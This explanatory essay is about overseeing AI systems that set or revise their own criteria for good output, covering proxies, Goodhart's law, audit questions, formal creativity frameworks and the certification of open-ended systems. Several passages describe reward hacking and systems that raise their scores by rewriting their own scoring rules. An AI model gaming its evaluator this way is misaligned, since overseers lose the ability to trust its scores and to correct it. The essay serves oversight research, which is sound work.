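# Overseeing AI systems that set their own criteria for good output

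## What it means for a system to set its own criteria

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce candidates and keep the good ones. A generator produces the candidates, which may be sentences, molecules, proofs or code. An evaluator then scores each candidate against a criterion, which is a stated or coded standard such as "the program runs faster" or "the answer cites its evidence". In most systems, people write the criterion and the machine searches for output that meets it. Other systems use a self-generated criterion, which they propose themselves, learn from their own activity or revise while they run.

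Engineers build such systems because good criteria are hard to write in advance. Du, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* that scientists who design drugs or materials keep adjusting their objectives as results come in, and that a search with fixed objectives exploits the gaps between the scoring model and reality. The difficulty is greater in open-ended search, which keeps producing new kinds of output with no final goal set in advance. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) explain in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that the experimenter in such a search usually encodes a guess about which pressures will lead to worthwhile results, rather than a description of the results themselves. Creative work raises the same problem. Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues (2024) write in *Creativity in AI* that the usual definition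 of creativity requires both novelty and value, because novelty alone would include original nonsense. But value has to be judged from outside, and that judgment can be biased and can change over time.

Supervision is harder when a system sets its own criteria. A high score on a test that people wrote is some evidence of the output's quality, but if the system wrote the test, the score may only mean that the test was easy.

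### Scores, proxies and outside checks

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) defines an evaluator as the proxy that a system optimises in place of true quality, which nobody can compute. A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for what people care about, as exam marks stand in for understanding. An evaluator can be a formula, a program, a simulator, a person or another AI model. One common kind is the language-model judge, a language model that rates an output or picks the better of two. It often uses a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for judging answers to one prompt.

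Many of these systems learn by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, which assigns a probability to each action in each situation. When developers train a language model this way, the model is the policy, its answer is the action, and the evaluator's score is the reward.

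Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt, which might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. The reward counter would show nothing wrong, so someone would have to look at the floor. Looking at the floor is an outside check, which is a measure of output quality that the system neither wrote nor optimised.

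Some checks on a system's output are more independent of its objectives than others. Du and colleagues hid their evaluation metrics from their agent while it ran, and also synthesised 28 of its antibiotic candidates and tested them on bacteria. The laboratory test is the more independent check, because one of the hidden metrics, predicted antibacterial activity, was also one of the objectives the agent started with.

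### Who sets the criteria

In the simplest arrangement, people set the criteria, as with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent for algorithmic discovery. According to Akhbari, the user supplies a starting program and the code that evaluates it, and the agent evolves the program against that objective. The user decides what counts as a high score, even though the agent may find high-scoring programs that the user never imagined.

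A system can instead learn its criteria from people's judgements. People compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the policy against those predictions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the policy therefore maximises a model of human judgement, not the judgement itself. Nobody wrote this criterion down; it is encoded in the reward model's weights, which developers fitted to sparse feedback from inconsistent raters. The criterion is not yet self-generated in the strict sense, because the verdicts came from people, but people already cannot read it.

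In the third arrangement, the system proposes criteria and people approve them. SAGA, an agent from Du and colleagues, has a "co-pilot" mode in which a planning module suggests new objectives each round and scientists accept or revise them. Its "autopilot" mode removes the scientists. This is the fourth arrangement, in which the system proposes, adopts and revises its criteria alone. Researchers in computational creativity discuss this case as creative autonomy. Language models can also train this way. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) describes a model that proposes rubrics for its own reasoning and revises them throughout training.

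Real systems often fall on both sides of these distinctions. SAGA also has a "semi-pilot" mode, in which scientists comment on the analysis of results while the planner chooses the objectives. In *EvoRubric* (2026), the model adds new criteria and retires those that no longer separate good answers from bad, while a base set of rubrics, the grader and the model that vets new criteria all stay fixed. *EvoRubrics* (2026), a separate system, rewards generated rubrics for agreeing with a set prepared beforehand, and has a second version that doesn't use the prepared set. Self-rewarding language models grade their own answers under an instruction that, as *EvoLM* (2026) notes, never evolves, but the model that interprets the instruction is the one being trained. So besides asking whether a system sets its own criteria, one has to ask which parts of the scoring it can change and who sees those changes.

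### A program that invents properties of numbers

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a program invents properties of the integers from 1 to 100 and scores each property by the share of those numbers that have it. Colton, Bundy and Walsh call this measure applicability in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, and they found versions of it in several mathematical discovery programs. The last column of the table gives each property's score under a second rule, which rewards rarity instead.

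| Property | Numbers that have it | Share | Rarity (1 − share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| equals itself | 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| is even | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| is prime | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| is divisible by 4 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| is perfect | 2 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| is 37 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Under the first rule, the property "equals itself" scores highest, although it is uninformative because every number has it. Being prime scores poorly, and being perfect, which means that a number equals the sum of its smaller divisors (6 = 1 + 2 + 3), scores even lower.

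Suppose the program then revises its criterion to reward rarity. The score for perfect numbers rises to 0.98, but "is 37", "is 38" and every other property that only one number has score 0.99. A property that no number has, such as "is larger than itself", would score 1.00 unless the program discarded properties without examples.

A rule that scores a concept only by the share of numbers that satisfy it cannot separate "prime" from "divisible by 4" or "is at most 25", because each holds for exactly a quarter of the integers from 1 to 100. This remains true if the rule favours a middling share and gives its highest score at 0.25. Mathematicians care about primes because every integer above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way (up to order), and a count of examples does not show that.

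Real systems have behaved like this artificial example. Colton and colleagues report that programs have used the number of examples a concept has in opposite ways. The early programs AM and GT marked down concepts with few examples, whereas a later program, HR, had a measure that favoured concepts with small tables of examples. More recently, in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) had a language model evolve scoring functions for mathematical concepts. Even the best of these functions overrated the concept "equals", which led to too many redundant or vacuous statements.

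### Why proxies fail under optimisation

This general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular form, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the mildest version, a candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, both measured from their averages. If the two are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, a candidate with score *s* has an expected quality of *s*/2 and an expected error of *s*/2, so on average half of the winner's lead is luck. As the system examines more candidates, the winning score and its error both rise. Akhbari calls this effect the overfitting tax, and notes that in an evolutionary search every candidate ever scored adds to it.

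Quality still improves in that case, but by less than the score suggests. It may not improve when errors have heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. The highest scores then tend to go to the candidates with the largest errors in their favour. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs an example of over-optimisation in which the goal is light-tailed but the gap between goal and metric is heavy-tailed. How much harm a proxy does therefore depends on how its errors are distributed, which a designer rarely knows.

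*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The regressional kind comes from selecting on an imperfect correlate, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. In the extremal kind, optimisation pushes into a region where the old correlation no longer holds. For example, properties with a fair number of examples often deserve more attention than one-off curiosities, but "equals itself", which is true of everything, does not. The causal kind arises when proxy and quality share a cause. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers run long, but padding an answer raises its score without adding information. In the adversarial kind, the policy actively manipulates the proxy.

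Experiments confirm this pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies against a learned reward model and found that the proxy score kept rising while true performance peaked and then fell. They measured "true performance" with a second, fixed model that stood in for human raters, so the result extends to human judgment only by inference. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar result in legal reasoning. Training raised the model's proxy score without a matching gain in correctness, and it made the model wordier, more prone to citations and jargon, and perpetually non-committal.

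Careful design cannot rule out reward hacking. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that, in any environment and for any true reward, no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be safe from hacking. Human-written criteria can therefore be hacked too. A system that can revise its own criteria can also raise its score by making the test easier, without changing its output.

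### Four questions for an audit

The integer program suggests what an overseer needs to ask:

1. What is the criterion?
2. Does the score follow it?
3. Does it match what people want?
4. Has it changed since people approved it?

The first question has a one-line answer for the integer program but may have none for a reward model. For a rubric, the text is only part of the answer, since the weights and the judge's instructions also affect the score. According to *EvoRS* (2026), recent methods update the criteria during training but generally don't change the procedures that turn criteria into rewards. An overseer needs to know both the criteria and those procedures.

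The second question is whether the scoring follows the stated criterion. If the code wrongly counts 1 as a prime, "prime" scores 0.26, and a recount is enough to find the error. Errors by a language-model judge are harder to see. The judge may reward length, for example, when the rubric specifies accuracy. Human approval of the wording does not ensure that the scoring follows it. Even in SAGA's co-pilot mode, where scientists approve the objectives, a separate module then writes the scoring code on its own.

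A program can pass both of these tests and still rank "equals itself" highest. Answering the third question requires comparing the scores with human choices, which developers often don't do. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, notes that nobody had compared the usual proxies for mathematical interest with the results that mathematicians single out. One proxy is the length of a proof relative to its statement. It is imperfect, because a routine computation can be long and Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines. Gangloff tested this ratio on Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors list the main results of each file. Within a subfield, the ratio placed a listed theorem above an unlisted one in about 69% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. A weighted mix of features of the statement and proof reached 78%.

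The fourth question matters because a change of rule may not show in the scores. The integer program's best score was 1.00 before the revision, for a property that every number has, and 0.99 after it, for a property that only one number has. On a chart, the score would look stable. Scores can also change when the rule does not. If the program extends its range to 1,000, the share of primes falls from 0.25 to 0.168, so an overseer needs a record of the data as well as the rule.

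*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) documents how the rubric for a single prompt about a rectangle changed during training. At step 50 it was mainly a checklist of outcomes. By step 350 it named particular equations, such as *y* = 24 − *x*, and by step 700 it had separate parts for setup, optimisation, geometric justification, final value and presentation. The later versions may well be better, but anyone who approved the rubric at step 50 approved different criteria from the ones used later.

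### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on these questions varies widely in kind. Formal theory can show that a failure is possible, or unavoidable under stated assumptions, but not how often it occurs in practice. Research on evaluation methods proposes ways to judge creative output and tests whether they give consistent results. Case reports, which date back to the discovery programs of the 1970s, show in detail how a particular system went wrong, but they seldom isolate the cause, and people tend to write up the striking cases.

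Controlled experiments are better at identifying causes, because researchers can change the criterion and keep the rest of the system fixed. Their weak point is often the measure of success, which may be another model's opinion. Laboratory trials avoid that problem by measuring a physical result, such as whether a molecule stops bacteria from growing, but they are expensive and usually cover a few dozen candidates. Studies of human judges examine whether the people whose approval is needed agree with one another, and whether looking at outputs changes what they want. That last effect, called criteria drift, complicates the fourth audit question, because the approver's standard may have changed even if the system's has not.

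## Formal theories of systems that change their standards

The philosopher Margaret Boden described creative work as movement through a conceptual space, such as the set of all melodies in a given style. Exploratory creativity finds new points in the space, and transformational creativity changes the rules that define it. *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) expresses this account mathematically, with separate sets of rules for what belongs to the space, how to search it and how to value the results. A system that sets its own criteria changes its rules for value, but Wiggins worked out only how the rules for membership and search can change, and left changes in the rules for value to future work.

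### Rules for membership, search and value

The framework begins with a universe, U, of every possible concept, finished or unfinished. R is the set of rules that determines which members of U count as artefacts of the relevant kind. T is the set of rules a particular creator uses to search, and E is the set used to assign value. In Wiggins's example, an expert organist and a struggling student both harmonise a hymn tune in the style of Bach. They share R but have very different T. E is also separate, because a harmonisation can obey every rule of the style and still be dull.

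R and E each assign every concept a number from 0 to 1, and a concept passes if it scores at least 0.5. The conceptual space is the set of concepts in U that pass R. T takes an ordered list of concepts and returns a new list, and it may use R and E to do so.

The three sets of rules may not fit together. Wiggins names three kinds of "uninspiration", in which valued concepts are missing or out of reach, and three kinds of "aberration", in which the search produces concepts that R excludes.

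| Failure | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeless uninspiration | E values nothing in the universe | Only the designer can repair it |
| Conceptual uninspiration | E values nothing that R admits | Change R or E, or let the search stray outside R |
| Generative uninspiration | T reaches nothing that E values | Change T, and perhaps R |
| Perfect aberration | T strays outside R, and E values everything it finds there | Extend R to admit the finds |
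| Productive aberration | T strays outside R, and E values some of what it finds there | Extend R to admit the valued finds, and change T to avoid the rest |
| Pointless aberration | T strays outside R, and E values nothing it finds there | Change T |

The program that invents properties of the integers from 1 to 100 can show several of these. Suppose R allows only properties of the form "is divisible by *d*", where *d* is an odd number from 3 upwards. T starts at *d* = 3 and adds 1 at each step. E scores a property by the share of the numbers that have it. The highest-scoring property that R allows is "is divisible by 3", at 0.33, so this is a case of conceptual uninspiration, in which nothing in the conceptual space reaches 0.5.

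If the designer widens R to include every *d* from 2 upwards, the space contains one valued property, "is even". But T starts at 3 and counts upwards, so it never reaches 2. The program now has generative uninspiration and needs a different search.

Under the original R, T also produces properties that R excludes, such as "is divisible by 4" and "is divisible by 6". None of these has a share above 0.25, so the aberration is pointless and T should stop producing them.

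### When the rules for value change

Suppose the program now switches E from share to rarity. It still produces exactly the same properties in the same order, but every one scores at least 0.67, and the conceptual uninspiration disappears. The pointless aberration becomes perfect aberration, which reverses the remedy. The program should now extend R to admit "is divisible by 4", whereas before it should have stopped producing that property.

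All six failures are defined by what counts as valuable under E, so a system that can rewrite E can remove any of the diagnoses without improving its output. Wiggins lists changing E among the remedies for conceptual uninspiration but does not specify how to change it.

Wiggins does have a test for changes to R and T. He treats transformational creativity as a search, one level up, through possible versions of R and T. A new version counts as valuable if it adds at least one new concept that the existing E values. One of Boden's examples is August Kekulé's proposal that carbon atoms can form rings as well as chains. It changed which molecular structures were considered possible, but chemists could judge it by the same standard as before, which was whether it explained the chemical data. Wiggins wants E to be independent of R because, if E valued only what R already admits, no change to R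 could pass the test.

The test is hard to extend to changes in the standard E itself. If the old E is used to judge a new standard, the change counts as an improvement only if it leads the search to more of what the old E already rated highly, however different the new criteria are. Judging by the new E instead lets almost any change pass, because the system can pick a standard that its existing output already meets.

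Ritchie's *A closer look at creativity as search* reworks the framework so that the higher-level search covers whole systems, including their value functions. That search needs a value function to compare the candidates, so the same difficulty arises at the higher level. Ritchie also distinguishes internal measures, which use the system's own rules for membership and value, from external measures such as human judgements. External measures are suitable for assessing how well the system has done, but only internal ones make sense within the system's higher-level search.

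A system that revises E by internal measures therefore cannot provide independent evidence that the revision improved E. An overseer with good records can still establish that E changed and score the same outputs under the old and new versions. Judging whether the new version is better requires an outside check, such as the tests researchers apply to creative programs.

*A General Framework for Describing Creative Agents* (Velardo and Vallati, 2016) formalises changes to the evaluation function, E. Its update operator takes the current E and an artefact, which can come from the system itself or from another system, and returns a new E.

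Formal theories of systems that change their standards include two limiting cases. An "always satisfied" system gives everything top marks, which amounts to not evaluating at all, so its output is a random selection from whatever it can generate. A "random walk" system changes its standards without reference to any artefact, so it cannot learn. An overseer would quickly notice the always satisfied system because its scores never vary. The random walk is harder to detect because the system applies definite standards at any given moment.

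Velardo and Vallati also encourage researchers to build systems whose work is judged only by other AI systems, although they accept that people are unlikely to understand this form of creativity. This arrangement would remove the human judgements that Ritchie counts as external.

### How a system could acquire its own standards

If every search through rules needs a higher-level value function, the chain has to end somewhere. Jennings (2008), in *Developing Creativity*, suggests that it ends in a society, where the ultimate standard emerges from the interactions between creators. The argument starts from a common complaint about creative programs, that they are only elaborate tools for expressing the programmer's creativity. Jennings answers that a system escapes the complaint if it has "creative autonomy", which has three conditions:

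- Autonomous evaluation: the system can judge a creation without consulting anyone while it forms its opinion. It may have learned its standards from others, and it may ask for opinions at other times.
- Autonomous change: the system starts and guides changes to its standards. Outside events may prompt a change, but nobody tells the system when to change or whether its new standards are acceptable.
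- Non-randomness: neither the evaluations nor the changes are purely random, although the system may, for example, try out random adjustments.

Overseers often require people to approve each new criterion, but this conflicts with autonomous change because the system then depends on someone else to tell it whether its standards are acceptable. SAGA therefore lacks creative autonomy in its co-pilot mode, where scientists approve the objectives, although this lack of autonomy is the main reason an overseer would choose that mode.

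Jennings argues that autonomy requires more contact with others. A system that learns from a single critic can at best hold a distorted copy of that critic's standards. The critic can also steer the system by giving extreme and inconsistent ratings or repeatedly asking for explanations, since either would trigger changes in its standards. The critic could stop asking once the standards were satisfactory.

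When there are many critics, the system weighs each critic's opinion by how much it likes that critic. Changes in the critics' opinions may cancel out, or they may build up until one more change sets off a series of adjustments. No single critic can then easily predict or control the result.

Jennings sketches three processes, all borrowed from human psychology, by which a system that starts with only a blend of other people's opinions could acquire and adjust standards of its own. In one, cognitive dissonance, the system remembers its past successes and cannot tolerate a large fall in their average value. Suppose, to simplify, that the system's opinion is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.8 on a mentor's rating and 0.2 on another critic's. The mentor rates an early piece 0.9 and the critic rates it 0.4, so the system rates it 0.80. The mentor then attacks a very similar piece, and the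 system infers that the mentor would now give the early one 0.3, which would lower its own rating to 0.32. To prevent this, the system adds a standard of its own under which the early piece is still good.

Standards can also come from false inferences. People who explain a preference often give reasons that played no part in it, and Jennings cites research in which people explained why they preferred one of several identical products. A system might do the same, because its evaluations may rest on stored examples and neural networks that it cannot fully put into words. When someone asks it for a critique, it constructs rules that roughly fit its evaluations. If it then adopts those rules as standards, its later evaluations will partly follow them instead of the process that produced the original verdicts. An auditor who asks such a system to state its criteria could therefore change them.

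The last process, selective acceptance seeking, applies once the system has standards. The system keeps its standards within some distance of those held by the critics it favours, so when a favoured critic's standards change, the system may partly adjust its own to match.

These processes are sketches, and Jennings says the claim about many critics still needs an empirical demonstration. The argument also suits an overseer less well than an artist, because an overseer is one critic among many, and whatever protects the system from a manipulative critic also protects it from one trying to correct a mistake. Cognitive dissonance has the further drawback of producing standards that favour the system's past work, and from outside these may look the same as standards the system lowered to raise its score.

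### Open-endedness for an observer

Another way to fix the standard is to give it to an observer outside the system who tries to predict its output. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) uses such an observer to define open-endedness. A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if the sequence of artefacts it produces is both novel and learnable.

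The observer studies artefacts 1 to *t* and then predicts a later artefact, *k*. The loss ℓ(*t*, *k*) measures how bad the prediction is, and 𝔼 denotes an average over any randomness in the system. Novelty means that, for an observer who stops learning, there is always a less predictable artefact further ahead:

For every *t* and every *k* > *t*, there is a *k′* > *k* such that 𝔼[ℓ(*t*, *k′*)] > 𝔼[ℓ(*t*, *k*)].

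Learnability means that a longer history always makes a given future artefact easier to predict:

For every *k* and all *t* < *t′* < *k*, 𝔼[ℓ(*t′*, *k*)] < 𝔼[ℓ(*t*, *k*)].

A television that shows random static fails the novelty condition. Once the observer has learned the distribution of the static, later static is no harder to predict than earlier static. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, it fails the learnability condition, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the later ones.

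Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. An oracle who knew the perfect strategy would find nothing novel in its play. An average player finds its play novel early in training but at some point can no longer learn from it, and for that player the program stops being open-ended. Hughes and colleagues connect this to safety, arguing that people need at least a partial understanding of new artefacts to give informed oversight, and that a system is no longer open-ended for people who can't understand what it produces.

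An open-ended system may also leave large gaps in what it explores. Other researchers found strategies amateurs can learn that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero.

The observer's loss determines which features of an artefact matter, so the definition has no separate term for interestingness. The observer must fix this loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise the observer could replace the real artefacts with others that happened to be novel and learnable. The fixed loss plays the same role as the unchanged E in Wiggins's test.

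Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to observe itself and use what it observes to improve itself. They call this kind of observer a "proxy observer". A language model can fill this role, as in OMNI, which uses one to judge which tasks are interesting. If the system can alter its proxy observer, the loss is no longer fixed, and the system's judgment of its own novelty is no longer independent.

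Some very dull systems satisfy the definition. One example is a diary of coin tosses in which each edition reprints the previous one and adds a new toss. Someone who has read edition 10 knows the first ten tosses of edition 20 and has to guess the other ten. If the loss is the number of missing bits, one per unknown toss, then ℓ(*t*, *k*) = *k* − *t*. This rises with *k* and falls with *t*, so the diary is both novel and learnable. An observer with no interest in coin tosses can choose a different loss and reach a different verdict, but then the verdict depends mostly on the choice of loss.

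Definitions that leave out the observer have a similar problem. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2018) begins by defining a system as open-ended if, whatever state it is in, it reaches a more complex one at some other time. One standard measure of a state's complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

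A program that lists every string of 0s and 1s in order (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on) counts as open-ended. There are only finitely many short programs, so only finitely many strings have a complexity below any given limit. Since the list never repeats a string, the complexity of its strings eventually exceeds any limit. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove more generally that, for a class of measures that includes this one, a computable system is open-ended exactly when it produces infinitely many different states.

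They respond with a stronger definition, which does not allow complexity to drop by much, and with measures that treat random strings as simple. The listing's complexity, as measured by the shortest program, drops whenever the listing reaches a long row of zeros. They then argue that, for three of the new measures, a system can meet the stronger definition only if it is undecidable. This means, roughly, that no algorithm can always work out when the system will be in a state adapted to its environment, even from a complete description of its rules and starting point.

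If this result applied to real AI systems, it would rule out a general method for forecasting the most open-ended ones, but it would not prevent inspection of each state as it appeared. The model assumes infinitely many possible states, which no physical computer has.

### Certifying a system that keeps changing

Poor forecasts matter most when someone has to declare a system safe. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adopt the definition of Hughes and colleagues and argue that a safety certificate for an open-ended system does not last. Let *h* be the harm that an artefact does. The risk of a future artefact *k*, as estimated at time *t*, is the average harm that the observer expects given what it has learned so far:

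risk(*t*, *k*) = 𝔼[*h*(artefact *k*) | the observer's knowledge at *t*].

An artefact is acceptably safe if its risk is no higher than a threshold ε. Certification fails if one future artefact looks safe but a later one does not, that is, if risk(*t*, *k*) ≤ ε but risk(*t*, *k\**) > ε for some *t* < *k* < *k\**.

Part of the argument follows from novelty alone. If an observer stops learning at time *t*, the system will always later produce an artefact that the observer finds less predictable, so a one-time study of early artefacts is an unreliable guide to later ones. Sheth and colleagues contrast this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward at least suggests which behaviour to expect.

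They also conclude that the observer gives the less predictable artefact a lower probability on average, which does not quite follow. Suppose the observer always gives one artefact a probability of 0.5, and gives another 0.9 half the time and 0.2 the other half. The second artefact has the higher average loss (0.86 against 0.69, on the usual logarithmic scale) but also the higher average probability (0.55 against 0.5). The argument still holds, because the higher loss is enough to show that prediction gets worse.

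Novelty does not imply harm, however. The coin-toss diary is always novel but never hurts anyone, so its certificate never fails. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in a parallel argument, which replaces harm with a measure of how badly an artefact fits human values. They write that this version cannot be derived from novelty and learnability alone, because it also needs a notion of alignment with human values.

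The version about harm also needs the added assumption that either the system can produce harmful artefacts and nothing steers it away from them, or observers should treat anything they cannot predict as risky. This assumption is plausible for a system that designs molecules but much less so for one that composes chess problems.

The formula also describes a milder problem than the argument suggests. Both risks are estimates made at time *t*, so the observer already expects the later artefact to be too dangerous and can refuse the certificate. It would be more worrying if the observer wrongly rated the later artefact as safe. To cover that case, the second half of the condition would have to use the actual harm or a better-informed observer's estimate.

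An obvious reply is to keep checking. Sheth and colleagues themselves call for continuous evaluation, with tests that change as the system does. Learnability supports this, because every new artefact improves the observer's predictions of later ones. But an overseer who checks at every step cares most about the next artefact, and the definition puts no limit on how surprising that can be. Three versions of the diary make the point. In each, edition *n* reprints everything before it and adds a different amount of new information. (A heavily biased coin supplies less than one bit per toss, because its result is nearly certain.)

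| New information in edition *n* | Loss on edition 20 after reading edition 10 | Loss on the next edition, as the diary goes on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 10 bits | Stays at 1 bit |
| *n* bits | 155 bits | Grows without limit |
| 1/2ⁿ bits | About 0.001 bits | Shrinks towards zero |

All three diaries are novel and learnable. If the amount of new information shrinks over time, even a reader who stopped long ago is rarely surprised. A reader who studies every edition still finds each new one harder to predict than the last if the amount grows. Knowing that a system meets the definition is therefore not enough to tell whether continual re-evaluation will keep up with it.

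Sheth and colleagues propose a complexity budget, which limits how much successive artefacts may differ. The budget would rule out the growing diary but not every harmful change, since a small change to a molecule can make it toxic.

Re-evaluation also requires a fixed standard. The formula for alignment uses the observer's own model to measure it, and that model changes with every artefact the observer sees. Sheth and colleagues warn that people's preferences may adapt to what machines produce, and this criteria drift would make the standard even less stable.

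They also suggest overseeing such systems with AI that evolves alongside them and may itself be open-ended. By their own argument, a one-time certificate for that overseer would not last either. Continual checking solves this problem if the checks come before the damage and someone can tell whether the standard has changed.

### Incentives at three levels

Some artefacts are agents that learn, and these can acquire goals that nobody wrote down. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels at which the search that produces these agents can go wrong. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, including safety. The explicit incentives are the pressures the experimenter builds into the search. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents in effect pursue.

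Their case study is biological evolution, which they treat as if its ideal objective were to produce beneficial intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which seems unrelated to that objective. The agent incentives include hunger and sexual desire, which once served survival and reproduction but do so less well now that food is plentiful in rich countries and birth control is available.

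When a system rewrites its scoring code, it changes its explicit incentives, and an overseer can find the change by comparing the two versions. Agent incentives can shift even when the scoring code stays the same, for example because the agent's surroundings have changed. No file lists agent incentives, so an overseer has to infer them from the agent's behaviour or internal workings.

Ecoffet and colleagues think some gaps between levels can be beneficial. They argue that much of what people find worthwhile, including creativity, love and justice, exists because humans pursue ends other than reproduction. An open-ended search might likewise produce agents that are better than its explicit incentives required. A designer who forced agents to follow those incentives exactly would lose this benefit.

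The example offers limited reassurance because it is a single case and the people who approve of the outcome are products of it. They judge the departure from reproductive success by values that came from that departure, much as output might be judged by an E that was revised to fit it. People living with a new kind of agent could not assume that its standards would favour them too.

### From possible failures to failure rates

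None of these theories gives a failure rate. The certification condition, for example, is met if an endless sequence contains even one unacceptable artefact, so it doesn't distinguish a system that produces one in a billion from a system that produces one in every two. Real rates depend on details the formalisms don't specify, such as how the search proposes changes, how often people check and how quickly a bad artefact does damage.

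Ecoffet and colleagues found mixed evidence in other open-ended processes. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape what such a process has made. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological harm and had no effect on the pest.

For AI, Ecoffet and colleagues propose a direct measurement in which researchers run an open-ended search for a fixed time, split it into copies that differ only in their random seeds, and record how far the copies drift apart. If the copies stayed close together, past runs would help somewhat in forecasting the next one, but if they scattered, overseers would have to watch each run separately.

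## Methods for judging creative and open-ended systems

Researchers in computational creativity build programs that write poems, compose music or invent mathematics, and since about 2001 they have proposed methods for judging the results. Researchers in open-ended search use other methods, which mostly measure how much novelty a system produces. Nearly all of these methods rely on a rating of what is good, usually supplied by people. When the system supplies the rating itself, people can still learn more from some methods than from others.

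### Ritchie's 18 criteria

A joke generator can fail by producing weak jokes or by producing sentences that nobody would recognise as jokes. *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (Ritchie, 2007) therefore starts from two ratings, each between 0 and 1. Typicality, typ(*x*), is the extent to which an output *x* belongs to the intended kind. Quality, val(*x*), is how good an example it is. People normally supply both ratings. For instance, when researchers tested a joke generator called JAPE, judges rated whether each item was a joke and how funny it was.

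The method also uses an inspiring set, *I*, which contains the existing examples that influenced the program's construction. If *O* is the set of outputs from a run, then *O* − *I* contains the ones that are new. Each of the 18 criteria compares some quantity with a threshold θ, which the evaluator chooses. Here are three of them, where γ is the lowest quality that counts as good and |*X*| is the number of items in *X*:

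- Criterion 4: |{*x* in *O* : val(*x*) ≥ γ}| / |*O*| > θ. Enough of the outputs are good.
- Criterion 10a: 1 − |*I* ∩ *O*| / |*O*| > θ. Enough of the outputs lie outside the inspiring set.
- Criterion 16: |{*x* in *O* − *I* : val(*x*) ≥ γ}| / |*O* − *I*| > θ. Enough of the new outputs are good.

Other criteria involve typicality. Criterion 18, for example, measures how many of the new outputs are good but untypical, which would suggest a successful break with past practice.

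The program that invents properties of the integers from 1 to 100 shows what happens when the program, instead of people, rates the quality of its output. Suppose its inspiring set was "is even" and "is prime", and it outputs "equals itself", "is even", "is prime", "is divisible by 4", "is perfect" and "is 37". Suppose also that γ is 0.5, and that people rate "is prime", "is perfect" and "is even" above 0.5 and the rest below. The table compares people's ratings with the program's two scoring rules.

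| Quantity | People's ratings | Program's rule: share | Program's rule: rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs (criterion 4) | 3/6 = 0.50 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Outputs outside the inspiring set (criterion 10a) | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Good new outputs (criterion 16) | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The program triples its result on criterion 16 by switching to rarity, without changing its outputs. The share rule gives the same result as the human ratings on that criterion, but only by accident. Each set of ratings has one good new property, but it is "is perfect" in the human ratings and "equals itself" in the program's. An overseer should therefore compare the two sets item by item.

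Eleven of the 18 criteria use quality ratings, five use typicality alone, and two only compare the outputs with the inspiring set. A system that supplies its own quality ratings can therefore influence eleven results. It can guarantee a perfect result on criterion 4 by discarding every candidate that its own function scores below γ, because all the remaining outputs then count as good, whatever the function measures.

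The criteria avoid this problem when humans supply the ratings, but they do not assess how the system chose its outputs. Ritchie excludes a program's internal workings on purpose, because people usually judge human creativity by its products, and because building a favoured mechanism into the definition would make it circular to ask which mechanisms lead to creativity. A program that rewrote its criterion halfway through a run therefore scores the same as one that did not, if their outputs are the same.

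The criteria are also awkward to apply. *Evaluating Computational Creativity* (Lamb, Brown and Clarke, 2018) reports that researchers usually do not know which thresholds to use and that the results are very sensitive to the choice. For a language model, the inspiring set would arguably include all of its training text, which is far more than an evaluator could read.

Ritchie also describes a related test for fine-tuning, which here means arranging a program's knowledge to produce particular results. The evaluator removes part of the knowledge, runs the program again and checks which good outputs disappear. If the lost outputs are all known examples, the removed knowledge served only to reproduce known answers. This test does look inside the system, but it still needs a rating of which outputs are good.

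### The creative tripod and a program that passes by luck

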